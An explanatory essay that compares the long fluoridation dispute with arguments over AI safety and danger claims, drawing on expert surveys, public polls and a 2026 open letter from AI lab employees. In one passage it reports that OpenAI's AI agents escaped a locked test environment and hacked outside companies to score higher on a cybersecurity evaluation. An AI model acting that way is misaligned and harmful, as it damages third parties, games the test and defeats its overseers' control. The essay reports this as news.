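# What the fluoridation controversy predicts about disputes over AI safety claims

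## Fluoridation and its unsettled questions

Water fluoridation means adjusting the fluoride in a public water supply to a set level to reduce tooth decay. Health authorities have endorsed it for about 75 years, and a small group of experts and a larger part of the public have disputed it for just as long. According to Scientific American's *Second Thoughts on Fluoride*, it was the one environmental health controversy most Americans had heard of before cigarettes, DDT or asbestos. Arguments over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is safe also combine official assurances with admitted ignorance, and the fluoridation dispute has left a long record of that kind of argument.

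Virtually all water contains some fluoride, a mineral. Where the natural level is low, a water system can raise it by adding sodium fluoride, hexafluorosilicic acid or sodium fluorosilicate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Development of Federal Recommendations and Regulations for Fluoride in Drinking Water* (2025). No federal law requires fluoridation. State and local governments decide, so towns have argued over it one at a time, and no single vote has ended the dispute.

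In 2022 about 209 million Americans drank fluoridated water, or 72.3% of the people on community water systems and 62.8% of the whole population. *Fluoride in Drinking Water*, Mary Tiemann's 2013 report for the Congressional Research Service, put the world total at 370 million people in some 30 countries, plus 50 million whose water naturally has about the right amount. Singapore fluoridates the water of its entire population, Ireland that of 73%, and Spain and the United Kingdom that of 10% each. Most other countries in Western Europe have stopped or never began. Tiemann attributed this to the fluoride people there get from toothpaste, free dental care in schools in some countries, a more sceptical public and stronger political opposition.

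### How fluoride protects teeth

Tooth decay starts when bacteria on the surface of a tooth ferment sugars and give off acid, which dissolves the enamel. According to Scientific American, fluoride counters this in two ways. Fluoride ions that touch the enamel replace some of the hydroxyl groups in its main mineral, hydroxylapatite, which makes the crystal slightly more resistant to acid. Fluoride on the surface also speeds up the deposit of calcium and phosphate, which helps the body rebuild what the acid has removed.

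Both processes happen on the outside of the tooth, where toothpaste can also deliver fluoride without anyone having to swallow it. The National Research Council's *Fluoride in Drinking Water* (2006) cited a body of research indicating that most of the benefit comes from such contact. Critics conclude that water is a roundabout way to deliver fluoride. The American Dental Association's *Fluoridation FAQs* still credit swallowed fluoride with strengthening children's enamel before the teeth come through. Supporters also argue that tap water reaches people who cannot afford a dentist, as the US Surgeon General did in 2004.

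Swallowed fluoride can also do damage. A child's permanent teeth form under the gums during roughly the first eight years of life. Proteins called amelogenins guide the growth of the enamel crystals, then normally break down and leave the enamel. High doses of fluoride keep them in place too long, which leaves gaps in the crystals. The tooth comes through with white patches or, in severe cases, brown stains and pits, a condition called dental fluorosis. Researchers also worry about bone, because more than 99% of the fluoride the body retains ends up in bones and teeth. Very high intake over many years can cause skeletal fluorosis, a painful stiffening of the joints.

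### From Grand Rapids to a federal target

Scientists had noticed that people in places with more natural fluoride had fewer cavities. In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water. The US Public Health Service issued its first guideline on fluoridation the same year, but it set only a maximum level. *Water Fluoridation in the U.S.*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, dates the first recommended level to 1962. Every Surgeon General since fluoridation began has endorsed it, including those in office before that level was set.

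From the 1950s on, hundreds of American communities fought over whether to fluoridate their water. Opponents argued that nobody had studied the risks properly and that fluoridation amounted to compulsory medication. The John Birch Society, a right-wing group, called it a communist plot, and supporters won partly by ridiculing claims like that one. In 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) named fluoridation one of the ten great public health achievements of the 20th century.

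The 1962 fluoride target ranged from 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L) in hot places to 1.2 in cool ones, because the Public Health Service assumed that children in hot places drink more tap water. Later research found that outdoor temperature makes little or no difference to how much they drink, and by then people were also getting fluoride from toothpaste. In 2011 the agency proposed a single target of 0.7 mg/L. Some members of the public said this was too high and others said it was too low. The agency's panel reviewed the evidence again and kept the number, which became official with the U.S. Public Health Service's *Public Health Service Recommendation for Fluoride Concentration in Drinking Water* (2015).

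### One scale for the doses

Most disputes over a fluoride study depend on which level of fluoride it examined, so it helps to see the official figures side by side.

| Fluoride in water (mg/L) | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | US target for fluoridated water since 2015 |
| 0.7 to 1.2 | US target from 1962 to 2015, depending on climate |
| 1.5 | World Health Organization guideline |
| 2 | US advisory level, meant to prevent stained teeth |
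| 4 | US legal limit |

The legal limit is nearly six times the target, and the two have different purposes. The target is the fluoride level a water system aims for when it adds fluoride. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limit because it treats fluoride as a contaminant, and it neither regulates nor promotes adding fluoride to water. The limit matters where groundwater picks up fluoride from rock. About 200,000 Americans have water at 4 mg/L or above, and levels in parts of Idaho reach 15.9 mg/L.

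The EPA reached the number 4 by simple arithmetic. It estimated that 20 milligrams a day was the lowest intake that causes crippling skeletal fluorosis, assumed that an adult drinks two litres of water a day, and applied a safety factor of 2.5:

20 ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 4 mg/L

According to the National Research Council, the EPA chose a safety factor of 2.5 so that the result would agree with what the Surgeon General had already recommended. A safety factor normally expresses how uncertain scientists are, but the EPA worked backwards from the recommendation to get this one.

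A person's dose also depends on more than the fluoride level in their water. Relative to body weight, infants and young children take in three to four times as much fluoride as adults. Researchers most often put the best daily intake at 0.05 to 0.07 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and Scientific American reports that a typical three-year-old could reach that from little more than a litre of juice or soda a day alone. Toddlers also swallow more than half of their toothpaste. Steven Levy of the University of Iowa tracked about 700 children from infancy and found that over a third took in enough fluoride as babies to run a high risk of mild fluorosis.

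Both sides can therefore use the scale to make fair points. When a study links harm to water at 4 mg/L, or lower IQ to exposure above 1.5 mg/L, as a federal review did in 2024, defenders of fluoridation can object that nobody fluoridates to those levels. Critics can reply that a child who drinks a lot of water at 0.7 mg/L and swallows toothpaste may take in as much fluoride as another child does from water with a higher concentration. Neither point establishes what happens at 0.7 mg/L, which researchers can learn only from studies at that level.

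### The committee of 2006

The law requires the EPA to review its drinking water standards periodically. For fluoride, the EPA asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, whether the 4 mg/L limit and the 2 mg/L advisory level were protecting people. A twelve-member committee of scientists and dentists, chaired by the University of Kansas toxicologist John Doull, met six times between August 2003 and June 2005 and heard from both supporters and opponents of fluoridation. Their task did not include fluoride's benefits for teeth. The members knew that some readers would expect a verdict on fluoridation, and they wrote that this "goes beyond the committee's charge".

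The National Academies' *EPA Standard for Fluoride in Drinking Water Is Not Protective* (2006) reports that a twelve-member committee found the EPA's standard of 4 mg/L too high. About one child in ten develops severe fluorosis in communities with fluoride at or near that level. Two members thought the tooth damage might be only cosmetic, but they too wanted the level lowered to prevent it. Nine members judged that drinking such water for a lifetime probably causes more bone fractures, while the other three wanted more evidence. The committee could not reach a conclusion about fractures at 2 mg/L, and it called the evidence on cancer "tentative and mixed".

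Both sides used the committee's work to support their positions. Paul Connett, a chemist who directed the Fluoride Action Network, a campaign group against fluoridation, called it a scientific turning point. The CDC replied that the committee had dealt with high levels of fluoride, and that earlier reviews had found fluoridation safe and effective. The EPA did not change its limit. Twenty years later, the EPA is reassessing fluoride's health effects. NGWA's *EPA completes protocol for assessing fluoride in drinking water* (2026), a notice from a groundwater association, dates the plan for the new assessment to August 3, 2026.

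After the committee had finished, Doull told Scientific American that scientists tend to think the matter is settled, and that a Surgeon General's praise is hard to argue with. But when the committee looked at the studies, it found that "many of these questions are unsettled" and that there was much less information than there should be after so many years. "In the face of ignorance, controversy is rampant," he said, and he thought this was why people were still challenging fluoridation.

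The unsettled-questions pattern takes its name from that remark. Doull's committee had examined limits for water with a lot of natural fluoride, and he used its findings to explain a dispute about water with a little added fluoride. He had some basis for doing so, since the committee also estimated how much fluoride people get from all sources. But it had not judged whether water at the recommended level is safe.

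Doull apparently did make that judgment later. *Response to Fluoridation Claims of Rick North* (2017), an opinion article in The Lund Report, an Oregon health news site, quotes him as saying in March 2013 that he saw no "valid, scientific reason for fearing adverse health conditions" from water fluoridated at the optimal level. The article's author, Steven Slott, cites an email from Doull. Slott is a dentist who speaks for the American Fluoridation Society, which campaigns for fluoridation, so the quotation is second-hand and comes from an interested party.

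If it is accurate, Doull did not necessarily change his mind. A scientist can believe both that too few people have studied a question and that the studies so far give no cause for alarm. But a campaigner can easily quote only half of such a position, using "unsettled" as a warning or "no valid reason for fearing" as proof of safety.

In the 2013 Congressional Research Service report, Tiemann gave much the same explanation as Doull, writing that research gaps "fuel this debate". The gaps she named concern long-term exposure to increased levels of fluoride, so she too was attributing an argument about low doses to ignorance about high ones. Neither she nor Doull tested this explanation, and there are reasons to doubt that it is complete. Someone who objects to compulsory medication will still object once the research gaps are filled. Singapore also fluoridates all of its water while most of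 Western Europe fluoridates none, even though both have access to the same studies.

### The pattern in four parts

The explanation is easier to test in parts. The first part is endorsement. An endorsing body is an agency, professional association or company that publicly vouches for a claim about safety or danger. Fluoridation has had many, including the CDC, the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization.

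A research gap here means a question that, according to a formal review, existing studies cannot answer. The National Research Council listed several in 1993, when it reviewed the 4 mg/L limit and asked for better research on fluoride intake, fluorosis, fractures and cancer. Thirteen years later, Doull's committee was still asking for more research on some of the same subjects. But reviewers almost always end with such a list, whether or not their subject is disputed, so gaps alone cannot explain why fluoridation became a public fight when so many other practices did not.

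The pattern also requires a minority of credentialed experts who reject the position most of their profession endorses. By Slott's count, three of the twelve members of the 2006 committee were long-time opponents of fluoridation, including Hardy Limeback, who was head of preventive dentistry at the University of Toronto. All three signed the committee's final recommendation. Jayanth Kumar, a New York state dental official on the same committee, dissented from some of its findings and continued to support fluoridation. Committee members had the same evidence but still disagreed about whether to fluoridate water.

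The last part is public rejection, when voters, councils or legislatures turn the practice down, as Utah's legislature did for the whole state in 2025. Rick North, the campaigner whom Slott was answering, has described how the parts can connect in one person's mind. In a comment under the article in The Lund Report, North recalled once thinking fluoridation harmless because the US government and the American Dental Association said so. Then a friend suggested looking into the research. North came to trust the 2006 report by Doull's committee most and used it as the best evidence against fluoridation, although the report had declined to judge the practice. North quoted it with page numbers and stressed its calls for further study. North also denied that the committee had looked only at 4 mg/L, and had a point, since its task included other sources of fluoride.

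### The claims about AI

Anyone looking for these parts in the AI dispute has to say first which claim is under attack. A reassurance claim is a claim that a particular AI system, or AI in general, carries low risk. A danger claim is a claim that present or future AI systems could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Much of the evidence for either comes from evaluations, which are tests run before or after an AI model's release to find out what it can do or tends to do. Developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue how much risk their models pose and why.

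In the fluoridation dispute, the endorsing bodies say fluoridation is safe and the dissenters say it is dangerous. With AI it is much less clear who makes which claim, and a prediction that fits one kind of claim may fail for the other. Endorsement, admitted gaps in the evidence and expert dissent seem to have led the public to reject claims about fluoride. It is unclear whether they have the same effect on claims about AI risk, and whether any such effect applies to claims of safety, claims of danger or both.

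## Which side of the AI dispute resembles which side of the fluoridation dispute

In the AI dispute, people with expertise and authority make both reassurance claims and danger claims, and some make both at once. There are therefore two ways to match its sides to those of the fluoridation dispute.

In the reassurance comparison, an AI developer's claim that its model carries little risk corresponds to the claim that fluoridation is safe, and outside critics and a wary public correspond to the campaigners against fluoride. In the danger comparison, the expert position is that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the dissenters are the people who call this speculation.

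| Part of the pattern | Fluoridation | Reassurance comparison | Danger comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Health agencies and professional associations say it is safe | Developers say their models carry low risk | Many AI researchers and some company leaders say AI could be catastrophic |
| Research gaps | Long-term effects of fluoride from all sources | What evaluations fail to reveal about a model | How systems that nobody has built yet will behave |
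| Expert minority | A few dentists and scientists | Researchers who doubt the developers | Researchers who think the danger remote or imaginary |
| Public rejection | Votes against fluoridation | Distrust of developers, support for slowing down | Indifference to the warnings |

In AI the two claims can both be true. A reassurance claim usually concerns a model that already exists, and a danger claim usually concerns later, more capable ones. Critics who use warnings about future systems against a claim about today's model make the same jump as campaigners who use findings at 4 mg/L against water at 0.7 mg/L. (AI models, unlike tap water, do move up the scale every few months.)

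A version of the danger comparison existed long before chatbots became popular. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) likened the dispute over AI to the "so called" debates about climate change and genetic engineering, and argued that experts agreed much more than one would think from the headlines. But Eden meant agreement about when human-level AI would arrive, and experts who agree on that can still disagree about the danger.

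Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, went further and treated doubt about the danger as what needs explaining. They distinguished denialists, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept some of it but question its extent. They also sorted the doubters' arguments by the kind of mistake they thought each one contained. This approach only works if experts have already accepted the claim of danger, and Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic researchers in the field, is not a neutral judge of whether they have.

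### How many experts back the danger claim

The list of organisations that endorse fluoridation shows the collective position of each profession, but not how many of the organisations' members disagree. AI researchers rarely take a collective position, so the evidence about what they think comes mostly from surveys.

In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the responses to one question, on the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

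The distance between those two figures shows how far apart the researchers were. Half of them answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to pull the overall mean up to 16.2%:

2 × 16.2 − 5 = 27.4

Other versions of the question gave similar results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as serious as extinction. If giving at least a 10% chance counts as taking the danger claim seriously, then roughly half the field, or somewhat less, did so.

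Both sides can quote these numbers, as both sides quoted Doull's committee on fluoride. People worried about AI can point out that few would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, while their critics can point out that a 5% estimate means the typical researcher thought AI would very probably not wipe out humanity.

The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024, but the results were not yet out when it was written. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, was still comparing AI models' answers with the 2023 survey answers in November 2026.

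Newer studies mostly cover smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, panel members answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Assuming no new safety measures, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, the estimate was 21.5%. Assuming pragmatic safety measures, the panel still put the chance above 10% for five of the 24 risks.

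Those startling numbers depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe, which included any event that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. An expert who foresaw one extremely expensive cyberattack could raise the same percentage as an expert who foresaw mass death. The percentages are also averages across the panel, so they do not show how many members thought a risk negligible. And people who volunteer for three rounds of questions about AI risk probably take it more seriously than colleagues who decline. Self-selection can matter a great deal. For example, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard averaged 50.5% on an adapted version of the 2023 extinction question, which they answered beforehand.

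Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate forecasts for disasters of different sizes. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the researchers asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters.

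They also asked about the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters outside the field tend to give lower figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a prediction website, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% from all causes, with AI contributing about three of those five percentage points.

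Support for the claim that AI is dangerous depends on how severe the claimed danger is. At least half of the experts in the 2026 panel think a deadly or very costly AI event by mid-century is more likely than not. There is no agreed estimate of the probability of extinction, and far too many people consider it very unlikely to call them a fringe.

Experts come closest to unanimity on procedure. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how AI developments might be halted jointly by developers, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause if the tests find sufficiently dangerous ones. The sample was small, and the result supports neither the danger claim nor a reassurance claim, because someone who expects the tests to find nothing can favour them as readily as someone who expects them to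 find serious dangers.

### What the companies' own employees signed

In an open letter published on July 28, 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

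The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who also named some of the best-known signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

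The letter appeared a week after the disclosure that OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI also supported the letter's aim, writing in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to slow it.

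Supporters of the danger comparison can reasonably count this as expert endorsement. The signatories know the technology well, and most seem to have more to lose than to gain from a slowdown. Nearly a quarter withheld their names, which suggests that some expected signing to hurt them. A few people who have worked inside the companies have gone much further than the letter. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

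But the letter is weaker evidence about the profession than the number of signatures suggests. People can want precautions even if they think a disaster is unlikely, so a signature does not show how much danger the signatory expects. Google and Meta alone employ many times more people than signed, and nobody knows what the rest think. A company that is ahead of its rivals might also welcome rules that slow everyone down.

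The letter is a serious problem for the reassurance comparison, which needs an endorsing body that stands firmly behind its claim, as the CDC has stood behind fluoridation. The head of one leading AI developer and the chief scientist of another signed a request for a way to slow AI development. Opponents of fluoridation never had a comparable request to cite, such as one from the director of the CDC and a thousand water engineers asking Congress for a way to shut off fluoridation in case it proved harmful.

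### Whom the American public believes

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted between September 24 and 28, 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% chose "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

The result does not seem to depend much on which answers people are offered. When the Pew Research Center included a "not sure" option in February 2026, 16% chose it, but 63% still said AI was advancing "too quickly", while 19% said "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

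Questions about extinction are much more sensitive to wording. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll of adults released on September 30, 2026, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in total, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

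The question asked whether people were "concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Plenty of people are somewhat concerned about things they consider improbable, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how many Americans expect that threat. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, so most of the people who expect extinction rank other issues higher.

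General attitudes point the same way as the worry about speed. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five recent surveys, all of which used random samples instead of letting anyone with an internet connection join. Their sizes ranged from 1,320 to 3,488 adults. More people were negative than positive in every one:

- In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults about the growing use of AI in daily life. 52% felt more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. When Pew first asked in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one.
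- In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether AI would do more harm or more good. 55% said harm and 34% said good.
- In October 2026 Ipsos asked 2,545 adults what AI means for society. 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% called it "extremely good".
- Gallup, with 3,270 adults in May 2026, found the same 9% positive as Pew when it too offered a middle answer. The fifth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, covered 1,320 adults in June and July.

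Americans mostly side with the alarmed over the reassured. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted to slow down. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 81% in the same poll put safety above staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% put innovation first. The fluoridation pattern requires public rejection, which is present in the comparison with reassurances about AI but missing from the comparison with warnings about its dangers.

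People who reject fluoridation see more danger in it than most experts do. The public wants AI to slow down, but gives lower probabilities of harm than experts do. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance of the deadly or very costly event by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. The public also expects slower progress. In Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought that by 2030 AI would complete most software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the median member of the public said 2037. Perhaps many people want AI to slow down for reasons that have little to do with the disasters in the expert surveys. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

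The public is also politically divided. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said AI development was too fast. The gap seems to be recent. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI might end humanity, at 42% and 45%. By 2026 the figure for liberals had risen to 61%, while the figure for conservatives had barely changed, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

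*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. This limits the reassurance comparison to places where the public is sceptical, but does not rule it out, because acceptance of fluoridation also varies by country.

Finally, opponents of fluoridation have won votes that changed what was in their tap water, whereas people who tell a pollster that AI development is too fast aren't committing to anything.

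### Which comparison holds up better

The reassurance comparison rests on a real likeness. In both disputes, an institution vouches for something that reaches almost everybody, including people who never agreed to it, while important questions remain open. Experts object, and much of the public sides with them. A town council that heard the Surgeon General's assurances in the 1950s could not check the evidence, and neither can a voter who reads a developer's risk report today.

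No profession stands behind an AI developer's assurance as one does behind fluoridation. The CDC does not sell fluoride, whereas a developer that publishes a risk report is vouching for its own product. None of the surveys above asked experts whether a particular developer's assurance was correct. Low estimates of extinction risk don't answer that question, because they concern AI in general over decades, while the assurance concerns one model now. Calling critics of AI companies the new anti-fluoridationists therefore gives those companies the standing of a public health service, which they have not earned.

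The danger comparison is stronger on expertise. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared computing's highest prize for the work behind modern AI, have spoken out about the danger. In May 2023, many of the field's leading scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The International AI Safety Report, an official review, also covers threats as severe as a catastrophic loss of control. On this view, someone who dismisses these dangers as science fiction resembles the campaigner who thinks the CDC is wrong about fluoride.

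Yet the dissenters on AI risk are too many and too eminent to match the opponents of fluoridation. They include Yann LeCun, the third of those prizewinners. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives LeCun's estimate of the risk as effectively zero and Yampolskiy's as 99%. The danger comparison also treats those who warn of a hidden hazard as the establishment, although in the fluoridation dispute it is the opponents who give such warnings. People who warned about AI have also met with ridicule similar to that faced by fluoridation's opponents. Eden recalled that an American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking luddites, and supporters of fluoridation won arguments by laughing at the John Birch Society.

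A third view is that neither comparison fits, because there is no consensus to attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue along these lines in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that virtually every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. The most decorated AI researchers do not agree on whether AI could be one, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this disagreement "a sign of technical immaturity".

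Yudkowsky and Soares add that a field's immaturity is reassuring in most cases, because people who do not understand a dangerous machine cannot build one. AI is different because companies grow their systems through training and can make them more powerful without knowing how they work inside. Disagreement among experts is therefore not reassuring, though Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it does not prove them right.

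On extinction, the survey results support Yudkowsky and Soares on the main point. AI researchers' estimates of the risk range from zero to near certainty, so the profession has no orthodox position for anyone to dissent from in the way Hardy Limeback did on Doull's committee. But Yudkowsky and Soares also have a reason to stress the disorder. If AI researchers did have a consensus, the best guess at it would be roughly the 2023 median of 5%, which is far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

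They also overlook the claim of a smaller danger, on which experts come closer to agreeing. Most of the experts in the 2026 forecasts think AI will probably cause a deadly or very costly event by 2050, while most of the public thinks it probably will not. This is the closest the AI dispute comes to fluoridation's split between experts and laypeople, although the public is doubting a warning of danger rather than an assurance of safety, as fluoridation's opponents do.

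## What the fluoride studies found and what they left open

How reasonable it is to doubt fluoridation's safety depends on what the studies can establish. Most of the argument is now about how much tooth decay fluoridation prevents and whether it lowers children's intelligence.

Official reviewers have admitted research gaps on both. They find these gaps by deciding which kinds of study to trust and then counting them. A gap can mean that nobody has done the research, or that many people have done it but in ways the reviewers distrust or at doses far from the one in dispute.

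### How much decay fluoridation prevents

Krebs, Simon and colleagues recount in *Community Water Fluoridation and Birth Outcomes* (2026) that tooth decay among children in Grand Rapids had fallen by 60% by 1950, five years after fluoridation began there. Nearby Muskegon, which did not add fluoride, served as the comparison. Trials in other cities gave similar results. Fluoridation reached only 3.3% of Americans in 1951, but it spread rapidly.

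The design of these trials was weaker than their results suggest. In *Fluoridation: Errors and Omissions in Experimental Trials* (1960), the Australian dentist Philip Sutton objected that the researchers had used inadequate comparison towns and made too little allowance for chance and for differences between the dentists who examined the children. Muskegon stopped being a comparison town in 1951, when it began to fluoridate its own water.

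Tooth decay can fall in a town for reasons unrelated to its water. Rugg-Gunn, Lowry and colleagues (2026) support fluoridation in *Water fluoridation today*, but concede that a study comparing a town only with its own past is weak for this reason. In a better study, researchers examine children in two similar towns before one fluoridates, then examine children in both towns again some years later.

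In 2000, reviewers at the University of York, working for the British government, assessed 214 studies of fluoridation's benefits and harms. They gave none of the studies the highest quality grade, but still estimated that fluoridation raised the share of children without tooth decay by about 15 percentage points.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published its own review in 2015. It covered 155 studies and found 35% less decay in baby teeth and 26% less in permanent teeth, according to National Elf Service's *Water fluoridation effective at reducing caries*. For the 2024 update, *Water fluoridation for the prevention of dental caries*, the reviewers looked separately at studies from after 1975. In these, starting fluoridation reduced the number of decayed, missing or filled baby teeth by an average of 0.24 per child. The 95% confidence interval, the range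 of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, was −0.03 to 0.52. The estimate came from two studies with 2,908 children, and the reviewers had little confidence in it.

The interval includes zero, but a benefit of almost half a tooth fits these data as well as no benefit at all, so the review does not show that fluoridation does nothing. The IAOMT, an association of dentists and doctors that opposes fluoridation, presented the review to its readers under the title *Fluoridation is mostly ineffective*, which leaves out the upper half of the range.

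Rugg-Gunn and colleagues blame part of the uncertainty on Cochrane's rules for including studies. They count 59 evaluations from 1990 to 2010 that found fluoridation effective, though less effective than earlier evaluations had. Cochrane favours studies with a comparison town and examinations both before and after. That design suits new schemes, but over a long study people move away and the comparison town may decide to fluoridate too. Rugg-Gunn and colleagues want reviewers to accept methods that economists developed for drawing causal conclusions from existing records.

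Their complaint is fair, since a strict standard does create part of the gap, but relaxing the standard does not bring back the large effect. Ramasubbu, Lewney and Duane (2024), in *Investigating the effectiveness of water fluoridation*, assess LOTUS, a study of the treatment records of 6.4 million dental patients in England aged 12 or over. Patients whose water had more than 0.7 mg/L of fluoride had 2% fewer decayed, missing or filled teeth and 3% fewer invasive treatments than similar patients whose water had less, but they had lost just as many teeth.

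Even so, fluoridation in that study cost £10.30 per person over the decade, excluding the cost of setting up the schemes, and saved the health service £22.26 per person in treatment. A council could therefore accept that the effect is tiny and still vote for fluoridation.

### What toothpaste changed

The Grand Rapids researchers compared children who got fluoride with children who got very little. Fluoride toothpaste spread in the 1970s, and since then most children in both fluoridated and unfluoridated towns have used it. A modern study therefore compares fluoridated water plus toothpaste with toothpaste alone. Toothpaste already puts fluoride on the surface of the tooth, where most of the protection happens, so fluoride in water adds less.

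There is also less decay to prevent. If fluoridation cuts decay by 35%, it saves 1.75 teeth per child where children average five decayed teeth, but only 0.35 where they average one. In north-east England in 1987, Rugg-Gunn and colleagues found that five-year-olds in fluoridated areas had about half as much decay as those in unfluoridated areas in every social class, but the difference was 2.6 teeth per child in the poorest group and 1.1 in the richest. The same result can therefore seem large when supporters quote the percentage and small when opponents quote the fraction of a tooth.

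Cochrane points out that the old trials may still be a guide for countries where decay is very common and fluoride toothpaste is hard to get. They are no longer relevant to most American towns, where those conditions don't hold.

A smaller benefit also makes any harm matter more. At 0.7 mg/L, about 12% of people have dental fluorosis that bothers them and about 40% have it to some degree, according to Cochrane Oral Health's *Updated review*. The reviewers were unsure whether fluoride in water had other unwanted effects. A slight risk to children's brains, which might have seemed tolerable when fluoridation appeared to prevent most cavities, is much harder to accept when the benefit is a quarter of a tooth.

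### The evidence on IQ

When Doull's committee asked in 2006 for more research on fluoride and intelligence, it could cite only five studies of human populations. Researchers responded, and by the end of 2024 there were more than 70. Most of the studies, however, were of places with far more fluoride in the water than any town adds.

The National Toxicology Program, a US government body that assesses whether substances are harmful, reviewed this research in *Fluoride Exposure and Neurodevelopment and Cognition* (2024). It concluded with "moderate confidence" that children exposed to fluoride above 1.5 mg/L have lower IQs, and a federal court used this finding in ruling against the EPA. The programme had acknowledged in its 2022 draft that "more studies are needed" on whether lower exposure also affects IQ (quoted in Moore and Glenny, *Fluoride and children's IQ*, 2024).

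Several of the scientists behind that review then estimated the size of the effect. In *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores*, Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025) combined 74 studies, including 45 from China, 12 from India and none from the United States. They rated 52 of the studies as having a high risk of bias and 22 as having a low risk.

In the 59 studies that compared groups of children, those exposed to more fluoride scored on average 0.45 standard deviations lower on IQ tests. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so this is a difference of almost 7 points. In the 12 better studies, the difference was 0.19 standard deviations, or just under 3 points.

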